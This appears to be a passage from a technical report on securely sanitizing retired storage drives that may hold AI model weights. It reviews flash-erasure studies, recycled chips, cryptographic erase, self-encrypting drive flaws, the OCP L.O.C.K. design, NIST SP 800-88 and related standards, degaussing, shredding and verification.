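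These figures do not give a failure rate for today's drives, because the drives tested were early consumer models and manufacturers have had many years to fix their firmware. Even if the seven had been chosen at random from the flash drives then on sale, three failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 10 to 82 percent. The test shows that a success message does not prove that a drive was erased. This still matters to anyone who buys drives in bulk, because one bug can affect a whole delivery of the same model.

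The researchers next overwrote entire drives with ordinary write commands. Two passes were usually enough on the eight drives without encryption, but on one of them about 1 GB, or 1 percent of the data, remained after 20 passes. On another drive, they tested a commercial version of a four-pass US military standard. It removed everything when the original data had been written in order but left one fingerprint when the data had been written in random order, so a drive's earlier history can affect the result. One fingerprint is only 88 bytes, too little to matter for a model, but a gigabyte can hold about 500 million weights.

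Attempts to erase one file and leave the rest of the drive alone went worst. The researchers wrote files of 1 GB, applied 13 published or commercial methods to them and counted what was left. Selected results were as follows, with ranges where they repeated the test:

| Method | Share left on flash drives for computers | Share left on a USB drive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 4.3–91.3% | 99.4% |
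| The 35-pass method of 1996 | 0.8–4.3% | 71.7% |
| US Department of Defense, seven passes | 0.01–4.1% | 0–8.9% |
| British government, baseline standard | 6.3–58.3% | 0.6% |
| Pseudorandom data | 6.2–75.7% | 1.1% |
| Mac OS X secure trash | 67.0% | 9.8% |

No method worked every time. On the computer drives, the worst run of each method left between about 4 and 76 percent of the file, depending on the method. These numbers are minimums, because the researchers tested several methods on the same drive and a later one could destroy what an earlier one had missed. Deleting files and then overwriting all the free space 100 times left between 79 and 87 percent of the deleted data on a computer drive, and rearranging the remaining files made almost no difference.

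The failure of single-file erasure is the finding that applies most clearly to drives in service today. It results from how flash works rather than from bugs in particular models, and current drives still write changed data to a new place. The percentages would be different now, since TRIM is common and translation layers have changed. But overwriting a checkpoint file is still not a reliable way for a developer to remove it from a flash drive that stays in use.

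Wei and colleagues proposed a way to fix this inside the drive. Since writing can turn ones into zeros without an erasure, the translation layer could set every remaining 1 in an old page to 0, which they called scrubbing. On chips with one bit per cell, this caused no errors in neighboring data. On chips with two bits per cell, scrubbing a page always ruined one other page that shared the same cells, so the drive would have to move that page's data first. Apart from that page, only three of nine such chips had no errors. Scrubbing worked less well on denser chips, and manufacturers have since moved to three or more bits per cell, so it is probably harder to use now.

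In the same tests, a degausser, which erases hard disks with a strong magnetic field, left the data on all seven flash chips intact.

### Newer erase commands

The industry was then drafting a command to solve these problems, but none of the 12 drives had it. The command belongs to a feature set called Sanitize. Wei and colleagues write that it tells the drive to erase all flash blocks that contain user data, including blocks the computer cannot address. NVMe, the interface of most current data center flash drives, also has a Sanitize command.

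The standards for simpler flash devices developed in the same direction. *In Search of Lost Data* (Schneider, Lautner and colleagues, 2021) traces this for eMMC, a type of flash chip with its own controller, used in phones and televisions. The original eMMC erase command lets the controller delay physical erasure until a convenient time. In 2009 the standard added "secure" versions that finish erasing before the device accepts other commands. Later editions replaced these with an ordinary erase or TRIM followed by Sanitize, which forces the device to remove all data from the area the computer can no longer reach.

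According to their specifications, modern drives have the right command, and the 2011 failures came from older commands. Testing is needed to show whether manufacturers implement the new commands correctly, and public tests on the scale of the San Diego study are hard to find. *Data remanence on solid state storage*, a post to the Cryptography mailing list, called for someone to repeat the work on 2025 media and report how well modern drives perform. Manufacturers and government laboratories may well have tested these commands without publishing the results.

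Such a test is harder for an outsider now than in 2011, because many drives encrypt everything they store with an internal key, so their chips appear to contain noise both before and after an erasure. Wei and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommended that the commands be verifiable. In 2016, Diesburg welcomed the eMMC Sanitize command but argued that it gives no assurance unless someone can check that the data is gone. Diesburg suggested that drives give their owners a read-only view of the raw chips for this purpose.

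The Sanitize command is therefore a developer's best software option for erasing a whole flash drive, with an unknown but probably small risk that a particular drive model implements it incorrectly. The developer can reduce this risk by testing a few drives of each model, though a test through the normal interface will reveal only the crudest failures. Such a test would have caught the drive that reported success and erased nothing, but not the gigabyte that survived 20 overwrites, which was visible only on the chips.

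### Old data on drives sold as new

Flash chips can outlast the devices they came in, and some people resell them. In *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence*, Schneider, Fukami and colleagues (2025) examined 1,211 low-cost USB drives that vendors had sold as new and recovered recognizable data from 76 of them, or 6 percent. They found no sign of recycled chips in 435 expensive drives.

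According to the 2021 conference paper on an earlier stage of the work, two research groups, in Germany and the Netherlands, bought most of the drives through the online marketplace Alibaba. The German group paid about $2 to $4 each for drives of 2 or 4 GB and did not tell the vendors about the study. Analysts, mostly students, copied each drive in full and searched the copy for readable files, and senior researchers checked what they found. Of the 614 drives the groups could evaluate, 75 contained readable files.

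Most of the data had clearly come from other kinds of devices. Schneider and colleagues found system files from Android and Chrome OS, along with traces of smart TVs, a printer and a voice recorder. One drive held more than 10,000 images, many of them private photographs, and another held a recording of a private conversation. Two drives held an identical set of pictures that someone had created and deleted shortly before shipping, presumably to test the product. The researchers therefore attributed only 73 cases to recycled chips.

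This suggests that recyclers removed chips from discarded electronics and sold them, and that manufacturers built them into new drives without erasing them properly. The researchers describe an informal recycling trade in China in which a working memory chip is worth more than its raw material. Some chips had odd stamps, paint, scratches or handwriting on them, but none of these marks reliably predicted whether a drive contained old data. The supplier was a reliable predictor, because drives with old data were concentrated in a few suppliers' batches.

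That clustering makes the overall rate hard to interpret. The rate was 12 percent in the early sample of 614 drives and about 6 percent in the final sample of 1,211. The final sample probably includes the original 614, in which case the other 597 added only one find, unless the researchers reclassified some of the earlier ones. The 6 percent therefore depends heavily on which suppliers the researchers chose. Finding nothing on 435 expensive drives is reassuring, but even if they were a random sample of that market, the true rate could be as high as about 0.7 percent.

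As far as the published findings show, none of the devices came from a data center. Unlike a USB drive with one small chip, a large server drive spreads a file over many chips, so a single recycled chip would usually contain only a fraction of any model, and nothing readable if the drive had encrypted its contents. Still, the study shows that data can survive when someone dismantles a device, resells a chip and builds it into another product. A developer that sends a failed flash drive to a recycler can't assume that its chips have failed too, because the fault may be in the controller or circuit board, leaving all the chips working and worth selling.

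## Erasing data by destroying the encryption key

Overwriting a large hard disk can take more than a day, and overwriting a flash drive can leave old data on the chips. If everything on a drive is encrypted, its owner can leave the data in place and destroy the key instead. Engineers call this cryptographic erase. The owner of an 810 GB model then has to destroy only the key, which is usually 16 or 32 bytes long.

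### How cryptographic erase works

Encryption turns data into ciphertext, which looks like random noise to anyone without the key. Storage systems mostly use a cipher called AES, and they usually have at least two keys, one of which protects the other:

1. Before anyone stores anything, a random number generator produces a data key.
2. The drive or server encrypts each block with the data key on its way to the medium and decrypts it on the way back.
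3. A wrapping key encrypts the data key, and the system stores only this wrapped version. The wrapping key may come from a password, a chip in the server or another machine.
4. When the system starts, it obtains the wrapping key, unwraps the data key and holds it in working memory until the power goes off.
5. To erase the drive, the owner destroys every copy of the data key or every copy of the wrapping key.

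Destroying the wrapping key works only if no unencrypted copy of the data key survives. Wrapping the data key is still useful because when an administrator changes a password, the system re-encrypts one short key rather than terabytes of data. One wrapping key can also protect the data keys of a thousand drives, so the owner can erase all the drives at once by destroying it.

A typical cryptographic erase takes a fraction of a second, according to the 2025 draft of the NIST guidelines. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard explain that how hard the data is to read afterwards depends on the key or the cipher, whichever is weaker. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion values per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

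The disadvantage of cryptographic erase is that a failure tends to expose all the data. If one copy of the key survives, the whole drive is readable, whereas an overwrite that misses 1 percent of a drive leaves only that 1 percent.

Cryptographic erase can also remove a single model from a flash drive that stays in use, which overwriting can't do reliably. Some drives encrypt different partitions with different keys and can erase one at a time. Destroying a drive's key doesn't affect copies elsewhere, so a developer can also encrypt each model's files with a separate key before storing them. Destroying that key makes every copy encrypted under it unreadable, including those in old flash pages, storage pool replicas and mislaid backup tapes.

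### The conditions NIST sets

The draft rules out cryptographic erase as a way to purge a drive if someone stored sensitive data on it and did not sanitize it before turning on encryption, or if nobody knows whether this happened. On flash, for example, when software encrypts existing files, the drive writes the encrypted versions to new pages and may leave the originals on the chips, where they remain readable even after the key is destroyed.

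The key also has to be unpredictable. If a faulty generator can produce only 2⁴⁰ different keys (about 1.1 trillion), a machine that tries a billion per second will get through all of them in about 18 minutes, even if each key is 256 bits long. According to the erasure software company BitRaser, the final guidelines call for sound key generation and algorithms with a strength of at least 128 bits.

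Finally, every copy of the key must be destroyed. Organizations often keep a backup or leave a copy with a trusted party (known as escrow). Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft advises against relying on cryptographic erase in such cases unless the organization is highly confident about where the copies went and how people handled them. It also cautions about encryption software that runs on the server, because these products typically store keys where other software can reach them, such as in the file system. If the owner cannot account for every copy, the draft recommends combining cryptographic erase with another method.

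In the final guidelines of September 2025, according to NIST's announcement, Chandramouli and Hibbard widened the range of keys an owner may destroy, adopted an international standard for destroying them, and clarified when keys managed outside the drive are potentially acceptable.

A developer that has promised to preserve a model can't destroy its only key, but it can still meet the last condition by using a new key for each generation of archive media. Staff decrypt the model, encrypt it under the new key on new tapes, and check that the new copy works. They then destroy every copy of the old key, which makes the old tapes unreadable.

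### Where the key is when a drive leaves

A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it stores with a key held inside the drive. Its owner can't turn this off, so the drive almost automatically meets the condition that data be encrypted before it is stored. But if nobody sets a password, the drive decrypts its contents for any computer it's plugged into. An owner who sells such a drive without erasing it has sold readable data, even though the encryption would have made erasing it fast.

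A self-encrypting drive that has failed may be unable to destroy its key, and the key could still be there if someone repairs the drive. Setting a password before the drive fails helps, provided the drive can't recover the key without it.

With encryption software, the server encrypts the data before writing it, so the drive receives only ciphertext. The wrapping key may be in a file on the server's boot drive or in a security chip on its circuit board. If a technician sends only a data drive for disposal, the buyer gets ciphertext and perhaps a wrapped data key. If the whole server goes back to a leasing company, the wrapping key may go with it.

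Some designs split the key between servers. Stone's *Has anybody seen my keys?* describes one from the server maker Oxide, in which each server in a rack stores one share of a common secret. Any *K* of the *N* shares are enough to reconstruct the secret, but *K* − 1 of them give no information about it. In the simplest case, where *K* is 2, each share is a point on a straight line, and the secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Two points determine the line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one share isn't enough to find the secret. Larger values of *K* use curves that need more points.

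This protects well against the theft of a few drives, but less well when a company retires its hardware. Stone writes that the shares are stored unencrypted on small drives in the servers, though Oxide plans to protect them further. A company that scraps a whole rack therefore hands over all the shares unless it destroys them first. A company that retires the small drives one by one could eventually release *K* shares of the same secret, so it should replace the secret from time to time.

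The third option is a separate key-management service, a guarded system that sends keys to servers when they start. A retired drive then contains ciphertext and at most a wrapped key, and the owner can destroy the wrapping key even if the drive is dead or missing. But the service is an attractive target, and the operator must retire its disks and backups carefully. The service must also be available whenever a server restarts, so the operator has a reason to keep spare copies of the keys.

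| Where the key is | What a drive carries if it leaves alone | What changes if the whole server leaves | What the owner can do if the drive is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the drive, with no password | Ciphertext and a usable key | Nothing, as the data was already exposed | Destroy the drive |
| In the drive, behind a password | Ciphertext and a protected key | The server may contain the password | Rely on the lock, or destroy the drive |
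| In the server | Ciphertext, perhaps with a wrapped key | The wrapping key may leave too | Destroy the server's copy of the key |
| In a separate service | Ciphertext, perhaps with a wrapped key | The server may still be able to log in to the service | Destroy the key at the service |

For model weights, the separate service is the strongest of the three choices because it covers failed drives, which are the hardest to erase. The developer should also cancel a retired server's access to the service. Otherwise, a buyer who can reach the service might use the server's old login to request the key.

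### Flaws in self-encrypting drives

An owner who relies on a drive's built-in encryption has to trust the manufacturer. In *Self-encrypting deception*, Meijer and van Gastel tested whether that trust was justified. They analyzed the firmware of nine flash drive models that Crucial, Samsung and Sandisk made between 2014 and 2018. The companies behind these brands sold about 60 percent of flash drives in that period, but the nine models were only part of those sales.

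The researchers considered an attacker who has a switched-off drive and whose victim will not enter the password, the case that matters most for retired hardware. They judged the encryption compromised on the Crucial MX100, MX200 and MX300 and the portable Samsung T3 and T5, and probably compromised on the Sandisk X600. The result for Samsung's 840 EVO and 850 EVO depended on the circumstances. Only the Samsung 950 PRO was probably safe.

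The flaw was in how the drives protected the data key, not in the cipher. On several models, the drive checked the password but did not use it to produce or unwrap the key. Everything needed to decrypt the contents was already in the drive, and only the firmware's password check blocked access, so a person who gained control of the firmware could bypass it. Other models did use the password, but also kept a second way to get the key that required no secret.

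Meijer and van Gastel attribute much of this to the industry's standards. The older standard was meant only for access control and does not require encryption. The newer one, called Opal, requires AES and many features, such as multiple passwords for separately locked regions, but gives no guidance on how to connect passwords to keys. The compliance tests checked only whether a drive responded correctly to commands, so a drive with a useless lock could pass.

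Some users relied on the drives' encryption without knowing it. BitLocker, the encryption software in Microsoft Windows, switched off its own encryption by default if a drive advertised hardware encryption. After the researchers disclosed their findings in November 2018, Microsoft published guidance on forcing BitLocker to use software encryption, and then made that the default in a preview version of Windows 10.

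The manufacturers had known about the problems since early 2018, except for Western Digital, which owns Sandisk. The researchers told Western Digital about newer findings that December. All of the manufacturers confirmed the problems. Crucial released new firmware for its affected drives and Samsung did so for the T3 and T5, according to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*. Samsung recommended software encryption for the EVO drives. The study did not test Seagate's drives, but the company assured CERT/CC, a center that coordinates reports of security flaws, that its self-encrypting drives had certified protections against such attacks.

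These flaws matter most for drives that leave without being erased because they are dead, lost or stolen. If a working drive replaces its data key with a new random one, the old key is gone, so a broken password check no longer matters. Meijer and van Gastel also looked for poor random number generation, which would have undermined the new keys, but their discussion reports no such problems.

Wear leveling can also undermine this kind of erasure, because a flash drive that replaces a key may leave the old key on the chip, as it may with old versions of files. Meijer and van Gastel list this among the dangers designers must guard against. The three Crucial models avoided it by storing their keys in a separate memory chip without wear leveling.

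All nine drives were consumer or portable models, the newest from 2018, so the results do not give a failure rate for data center drives in 2026. But the study had a lasting effect on cloud providers, the companies that buy the most drives. The specification for L.O.C.K., a newer design, cites the study to explain why these providers generally don't trust drives to erase themselves and instead destroy them by default.

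### The L.O.C.K. design

Google and Microsoft introduced L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management) in August 2024 through the Open Compute Project (OCP), in which companies share data center hardware designs. Huffman and Prewitt (2024) said that existing implementations vary in quality, are tedious to audit, and take enormous effort to fix after deployment. They proposed one open design that every drive maker could build into its drives and outsiders could inspect.

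The OCP (2025) specification keeps the data key out of the drive's ordinary firmware. A separate block on the drive's controller chip creates or derives the key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts the data. The firmware can request that a key be loaded or erased but never has access to the key, so a firmware bug should no longer expose it.

To unlock the data, the block has to combine several other keys:

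- One belongs to the owner of the data, who may protect it with a password.
- One or more optional access keys come from outside, for example from a key-management service. They reach the drive encrypted, so the server in between can't read them, and the drive never stores them permanently.
- Another, called the epoch key, belongs to the drive and protects all of its data keys. The block computes it from two parts, a soft key that the drive's firmware keeps in rewritable storage such as flash, and a hard key that depends on a random number stored in fuses.

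Fuses are tiny one-way switches on the chip. To destroy the random number, the drive blows every fuse in the group that stores it, leaving them all in the same state and removing the earlier pattern. OCP considers it highly difficult to recover a secret from fuses blown this way. Unlike flash, fuses have no translation layer that could leave an old copy elsewhere.

Destroying either part of the epoch key erases the data. The drive can erase the soft key as often as needed, such as when it moves to another team in the company. Blowing the fuses is better suited to a drive that is leaving for good, because the specification allows for only 4 to 16 groups of fuses and each group works once. After using them all, a drive can switch permanently to a mode with no secret number in the fuses. It still works, but later erasures depend on the soft key alone, so an owner should check which mode a drive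 is in before selling it.

The design addresses two failures that matter for retired drives. A key may remain in the chips after erasure, where a laboratory can recover it, or a faulty server may issue the erase command incorrectly. The design addresses the second failure by letting the drive report whether its epoch keys are gone. OCP assumed attackers as capable as a national government, who might take a stolen drive apart or run their own firmware on it.

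Outside the protected block, the firmware still decides which key covers which part of the drive and starts the erasure, and each manufacturer builds its own encryption circuit. OCP therefore expects every product to undergo an external security review. L.O.C.K. can't help with drives already in service. It also can't help with a working drive that nobody remembers to erase, unless that drive's key depends on an external access key that the owner can withhold.

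OCP published version 1.0 of the L.O.C.K. specification in September 2025 and has since been preparing corrections. Microsoft describes L.O.C.K. as part of version 2.1 of Caliptra, an open security block for data center chips, and names Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm as partners. *OCP LOCK Integration* (Halvorsen, Lundin and Andersen, 2025) explains to drive makers how to add L.O.C.K. to their products. The industry body TCG has written a companion standard for the outside access keys. According to the specification, Google and Microsoft have committed to using the design in their storage products, but it is unclear whether any drive with L.O.C.K. had gone on sale by December 2026.

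If the design works as intended, cloud providers could resell drives that they now shred. That would reduce electronic waste, which is one of OCP's stated aims. It would also put many more used data center drives into circulation, and whether buyers could read the old data on them would depend on the quality of this one design.

### Physical access after retirement

RAND argues that encryption alone can't stop an attacker with physical access, but this argument mostly assumes that the machine is still in use, so an intruder can capture the password or take the key from memory. Meijer and van Gastel acknowledge both dangers and argue that hardware encryption protects against them little better than software encryption does.

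By contrast, they conclude that sound encryption software keeps data fully confidential when the machine is switched off and its owner knows that someone else has it. A retired drive is in this position.

RAND's statement could still hold in some cases. An employee might copy a key while the server is running and then buy the retired drive, so destroying the official copies of the key would not help. A drive might also return to service with firmware that someone altered during a repair. Or the drive's lock might be as weak as those on the Crucial drives. But if the key was never in the drive and nobody has copied it, encryption alone should protect a retired drive, even from a well-equipped laboratory.

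### Ciphertext that outlives its cipher

Cryptographic erase leaves the ciphertext intact, and a buyer of the drive can keep it for decades. The former owner can't re-encrypt that copy if the cipher becomes breakable, as DES did. The US government adopted DES, which has 56-bit keys, in 1977. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days. A drive encrypted with DES in the 1980s would be readable today.

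AES is much harder to break by trying every key, since even a 128-bit key has 2⁷² times as many possible values as a DES key. A large quantum computer could search faster, but the best known general method would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps for a 256-bit key. Longer keys are therefore the sensible choice for drives that will leave the building. Quantum computers are a greater threat to the public-key methods that systems use to send keys over a network, and L.O.C.K. includes newer methods for that purpose. Someone who has only the retired drive could not use that attack, because they would have no recording of the network traffic.

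Engineers have also become more cautious about how much data one key should protect. Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard (2026), in *The Storage Security Shake-Up*, explain that most self-encrypting drives use a form of AES called XTS. Older versions of the XTS standard set practically no limit on the data per key. The 2025 revision recommends at most 1 TiB (about 1.1 TB) and forbids more than 256 TiB. The presenters expect that most self-encrypting drives may have to change.

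The presentation justifies the limits by citing a high risk that someone will find the key by brute force. That seems overstated, because a larger drive does not reduce the number of possible keys. A more convincing reason is that two encrypted blocks may match by chance and reveal something about their contents. The upper limit equals 2⁴⁴ blocks of 16 bytes, and the chance of any match among that many random 128-bit values is only about 1 in 2 trillion. A 26 TB disk with one key exceeds the recommendation but is far below the upper limit. Following the recommendation would require 24 keys, and erasing the disk would then require destroying all 24 or a key that encrypts them all.

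Slow advances in code-breaking threaten model weights less than many other secrets, because a frontier model loses much of its commercial value within a few years as better ones appear, while a medical record can remain sensitive for a patient's whole life. A cipher that stays unbroken for 20 years would probably protect the weights for as long as most thieves would want them. A sudden break would be more serious because it could expose models that are still valuable.

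A developer that doesn't want to depend on a cipher staying unbroken for decades can destroy the drive as well as the key. Destroying the key first is safer, because a drive may spend days in a bin or on a truck before it reaches the shredder. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft suggests doing the cryptographic erase at the user's desk, before the medium goes to a sanitization facility. A data center can do the same at the rack, so that a drive lost on the way contains only ciphertext.

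## Sanitization standards, physical destruction and verification

A developer that retires thousands of drives can't leave each technician to choose whether to overwrite a drive, run a Sanitize command, destroy the encryption key or shred the drive. Many organizations take their rules from NIST's SP 800-88 guidelines, which Chandramouli and Hibbard revised in September 2025.

### How the NIST procedure works

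The procedure starts from the data. The type of medium matters only later, when staff pick a technique.

1. The organization classifies the data by the harm a leak would do. US agencies rate limited harm as low, serious harm as moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm as high.
2. It decides whether anyone will use the medium again.
3. It works out whether the medium will leave its control.
4. From these answers, it chooses to clear, purge or destroy.
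5. Staff carry out the choice and check the result. If the check fails, they try another technique or move to a stronger grade.
6. They record what they did.

Connolly, in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure software company Blancco, describes which grade the final text recommends for media that someone will reuse:

| Sensitivity of the data | Medium stays in the organization | Medium leaves |
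|---|---|---|
| Low | Purge if possible, otherwise clear | Purge may be enough |
| Moderate | Purge | Purge may be enough |
| High | Purge | Destroy |

If nobody will reuse the medium, destroying it may be the simplest and cheapest choice, according to the July 2025 draft.

In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard count a drive at a repair firm as still under the organization's control if the contract protects the confidentiality of the data. They count a drive as outside its control if it is sent back under warranty and the organization will not get it back.

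A private AI developer classifies its own data. Frontier weights seem to belong in the high category, because they are very expensive to produce and the developer can't revoke a stolen copy. According to the table, the developer should then destroy even a working drive rather than sell it.

Not everyone in the storage industry agrees. SNIA advises generally destroying a device only if other methods or their verification fail. Chandramouli and colleagues noted in January 2026 that many organizations find destruction less acceptable than they used to, and described it as the most certain method but also expensive and wasteful. The disagreement is largely about how far to trust a drive's firmware. If a developer encrypted the weights with a key that was never in the drive, and has destroyed every copy of that key, destroying the drive too mainly protects against mistakes by the developer's staff.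 The case for destruction is stronger if the developer relied on the drive's built-in erase command, because destruction then also protects against undiscovered firmware bugs.

### What changed from the 2014 edition

The new edition omits the 2014 edition's tables of instructions for clearing, purging or destroying each type of device. Chandramouli and Hibbard say they removed all details of techniques and tools except for cryptographic erase. They now refer readers to the IEEE 2883 standard, NSA specifications, or another standard that the organization has approved. Their reason, quoted by Connolly, is that techniques need regular updates as storage technology changes.

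The new edition focuses on running a sanitization program across an organization. BitRaser lists what the program's policy should cover, including the minimum grade for each class of data, staff training, the testing and calibration of tools, and the assurances that drive manufacturers must give. This focus suits the problem of model weights fairly well, because a better table of commands would not help with the drives most likely to leak weights, which are those that nobody tracked or that broke before anyone could erase them.

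A drawback of the change is that a technician who has only the NIST document no longer knows which command to send to a drive. Because an organization may approve its own standard, two companies can also both claim to follow SP 800-88 while treating the same model of drive quite differently. A developer that hires a disposal firm should therefore ask which technical standard the firm uses.

The revision also addresses the old practice of overwriting a disk many times, which many organizations copied from a US Department of Defense manual, DoD 5220.22-M. The number of passes in use ranged from one to 39. In the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote that people should avoid the practice because it adds very little protection. The final wording, as Connolly reports it, is milder and doesn't forbid extra passes. It says that several passes are unnecessary to clear some media, and that an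 organization that wants more assurance should purge or destroy the media instead.

### How the other standards fit

IEEE 2883 is a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE that sets requirements for sanitizing particular kinds of device. Its third grade is called "destruct" rather than "destroy". Hatfield (2022), in *IEEE 2883 Standard*, gave a broad definition of what sanitization has to cover:

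- every place that holds user data now
- every place that used to hold it, such as sectors the drive has retired
- every place that could hold it, such as over-provisioned flash
- anything that reveals information about the data and could guide a forensic search

The first three items cover the parts of a drive that ordinary overwriting can miss. A developer can also require vendors to meet the standard before buying from them. According to Chandramouli and colleagues, the NVMe specification and the Open Compute Project's specification for data center flash drives both refer to IEEE 2883 for what counts as a purge.

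IEEE 2883.1 (2025) helps organizations choose a sanitization method. IEEE is also preparing a guide, P2883.2, for cloud and virtual storage, and a standard, P3406, for implementing the two stronger grades of sanitization.

ISO/IEC 27040:2024 is an international standard that covers storage security broadly and treats sanitization as one part of an organization's data governance. It matters mostly for audits, because companies often seek certification under ISO/IEC 27001, whose companion list of security controls refers to ISO/IEC 27040 for storage. Chandramouli and colleagues say that auditors now check storage explicitly.

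The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets stricter rules for its own storage devices, including those that hold classified data. The latest edition found, *Policy Manual 9-12* (2026), is dated February 19 and has separate entries for ordinary hard disks, newer hard disks that use heat to help write data, optical discs and solid-state devices. A private developer that expects attacks from foreign intelligence agencies could reasonably use the NSA's methods, though no rule obliges it to treat its weights as classified.

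These standards leave some basic questions open. Four months after the final NIST text appeared, its two authors and their co-presenters listed among them how clear and purge differ, whether a purge should still have to resist advanced laboratory techniques, and what constitutes proof of sanitization. The laboratory threshold is vague. The examples in Hibbard's *Storage Sanitization* (2022) range from fitting a hard disk with a different circuit board, which a commercial data recovery firm can do, to X-ray probing, which may require the resources of a government.

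### Degaussing

A degausser exposes a disk to a strong magnetic field that scrambles the magnetized regions on its platters. It works on drives that no longer respond to commands and is much faster than overwriting.

A degausser's field has to be stronger than the disk's coercivity, the field needed to reverse the magnetization of its coating. Manufacturers have raised coercivity over the years because very small magnetic regions would otherwise lose their direction on their own. In heat-assisted drives, a laser briefly warms each spot so the write head can change it. At room temperature the spot resists change, and an older degausser may be too weak to erase it. Drive labels often don't give the coercivity, so Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft tells owners to ask the manufacturer.

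A technician can't easily tell afterwards whether a degausser was too weak to erase a drive. Degaussing ruins any current hard disk, because the field also removes the position marks that guide the heads. But according to the draft, it may make some media inoperable without sanitizing the data. The drive is dead in either case, so the technician can't read it back to check.

As the San Diego tests showed, degaussing does not erase flash memory, because a magnetic field does not remove the electric charge in the cells. Some hard disks also contain a little flash, which keeps its data after a degausser erases the platters.

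The final NIST text, as Connolly quotes it, states that degaussing "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique", whereas the July draft described it as a potential one. Degaussing can still purge an older magnetic disk if the machine is strong enough. A developer with both hard disks and flash drives should probably treat it as an extra precaution for the hard disks. Degaussing does not erase flash memory, so if it were the standard method, a flash drive mistakenly sorted with the hard disks would keep all the weights stored on it.

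### Shredding and particle size

A shredder leaves pieces, and each piece keeps whatever its surface held. The amount depends on the size of the piece and on how densely the medium stores data. In the early 1990s, hard disks stored roughly 100 million bits per square inch. Large modern disks store about a trillion or more. For a fragment of platter 2 mm on each side, which has an area of 4 mm² or about 0.0062 square inches, this gives:

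- at 100 million bits per square inch, 620,000 bits, or about 78 KB
- at a trillion bits per square inch, 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 MB on one side

The modern fragment holds up to 390 million weights at 16 bits each, nearly 0.1 percent of the largest Llama 3 model. A whole drive would hold about as many if a storage system spread the model over 1,000 drives.

Flash is even denser. Recent chips store around 20 billion bits per square millimeter by stacking cells in hundreds of layers, so a fragment of the same size could hold about 10 GB. Coarse shredding may also leave whole chips intact, because a packaged flash chip is less than 2 cm long and some machines cut hard disks into strips a few centimeters wide. Someone might then reuse those chips, since there is already a trade in recycled ones.

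The amount of data in a fragment is an upper limit on what anyone could recover from it. A drive's own heads need an intact, spinning platter, and a broken flash chip has lost many of the connections used to read it, so reading fragments would take a well-equipped laboratory. Each fragment would also contain only a small part of a model, so shredding still protects weights well against almost everyone.

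Standards bodies nevertheless no longer trust shredding for sensitive data. According to SNIA, IEEE 2883 does not approve shredding or pulverizing, both once accepted, because even a 2 mm square of platter can contain large amounts of recoverable data. The destruction methods it approves are melting and incineration, which can use more energy than a shredder. Connolly reports that the final NIST text, by Chandramouli and Hibbard, still lists shredding as a way to destroy media but advises against it for anything above the lowest security categories. Connolly's employer sells an alternative to shredding, but this report is consistent with SNIA's account of IEEE 2883.

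The NSA has instead demanded very small pieces. The 2020 edition of its manual accepted disintegration of solid-state devices if the particles measured about 2 mm along the edge. That is much finer than an ordinary industrial shredder produces, and someone has to measure the output, because worn blades cut larger pieces. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a shredder that runs without error but produces pieces 50 percent larger than the organization allows.

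A developer that sends unencrypted drives straight to a coarse shredder does not meet current guidance for its most sensitive data. Purging the drives first solves most of the problem, because any readable fragment would then contain only ciphertext or overwritten data.

Improvised destruction is worse. Hatfield says people really do scratch disks with screwdrivers or shoot them with shotguns. A hole through a platter destroys only the data where the hole is.

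### Checking one drive and checking the method

A drive can complete an erase command without error and still hold data. The new edition therefore separates verification, which checks whether the operation finished successfully, from validation, which is a decision on whether it removed the data well enough given how sensitive the data was.

For verification, staff check the status the drive or tool reports, any errors, and the device's health. After destruction, they inspect the remains. For validation, they also consider whether the technique suited the medium, whether the tools were approved and calibrated, and whether parts of the drive had become inaccessible. If someone degausses a flash drive and the machine reports a normal cycle, the drive passes verification but should fail validation, because degaussing doesn't erase flash memory.

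Reading a drive after sanitizing it is no longer a routine step. Suhler's *Storage Sanitization* (2023) describes a sequence in which staff issue the sanitize command, confirm that it completed, and then read some or all of the device to check that a known pattern is gone. Under the final NIST text, according to BitRaser, elaborate sampling is unnecessary after a clear or purge unless the organization requires it.

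Sampling takes little effort, though, and it catches large failures. If a fraction *f* of the readable space still holds old data, then *n* random reads all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1 percent remains, the chance that 500 reads all miss it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. A check of 500 reads would find a leftover 4 MB file on a 26 TB disk only about once in 13,000 tries. Like the data in a disk's retired sectors, a remnant that small matters mainly if it contains encryption keys.

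Sampling can't reach a flash drive's spare area, and a data center can't take every drive apart to test the chips. A sensible approach is to test each drive model and firmware version thoroughly once, then check every individual drive lightly.

Such tests are better at finding design faults than random ones. A firmware bug usually affects every drive with that firmware, so a handful of test drives will probably reveal it if it appears under ordinary conditions. But a sample that small can easily miss random faults. If ten drives all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would require about 300 drives to pass without a failure.

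### What a certificate proves

After sanitizing a device, the person responsible fills in a certificate, on paper or in a tracking system. BitRaser lists the main entries in the final text: the manufacturer, model and serial number, the type and source of the medium, the method and technique, the tool and its version, how staff verified the result, and who did the work, when and where. Connolly adds that the new form mentions validation.

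A certificate proves that someone recorded a claim about a particular serial number. It makes a named person answerable and lets an auditor check whether the claimed technique suits the type of drive. An auditor who reads "flash, degaussed" can spot the mistake without finding the drive, because degaussing doesn't erase flash memory. But the certificate doesn't prove that the data is gone or that the drive was destroyed. Its writer may have trusted a false success message, or a dishonest contractor could have copied the serial number from a drive it plans to sell.

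Drives with no certificate are the greater danger. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out in their draft that if an organization keeps records only when it sanitizes media, the records show that those devices were sanitized, but not whether it is sanitizing everything it owns. For example, an organization could have 1,000 perfect certificates after 1,010 drives have left its racks, with no record of what happened to the other ten.

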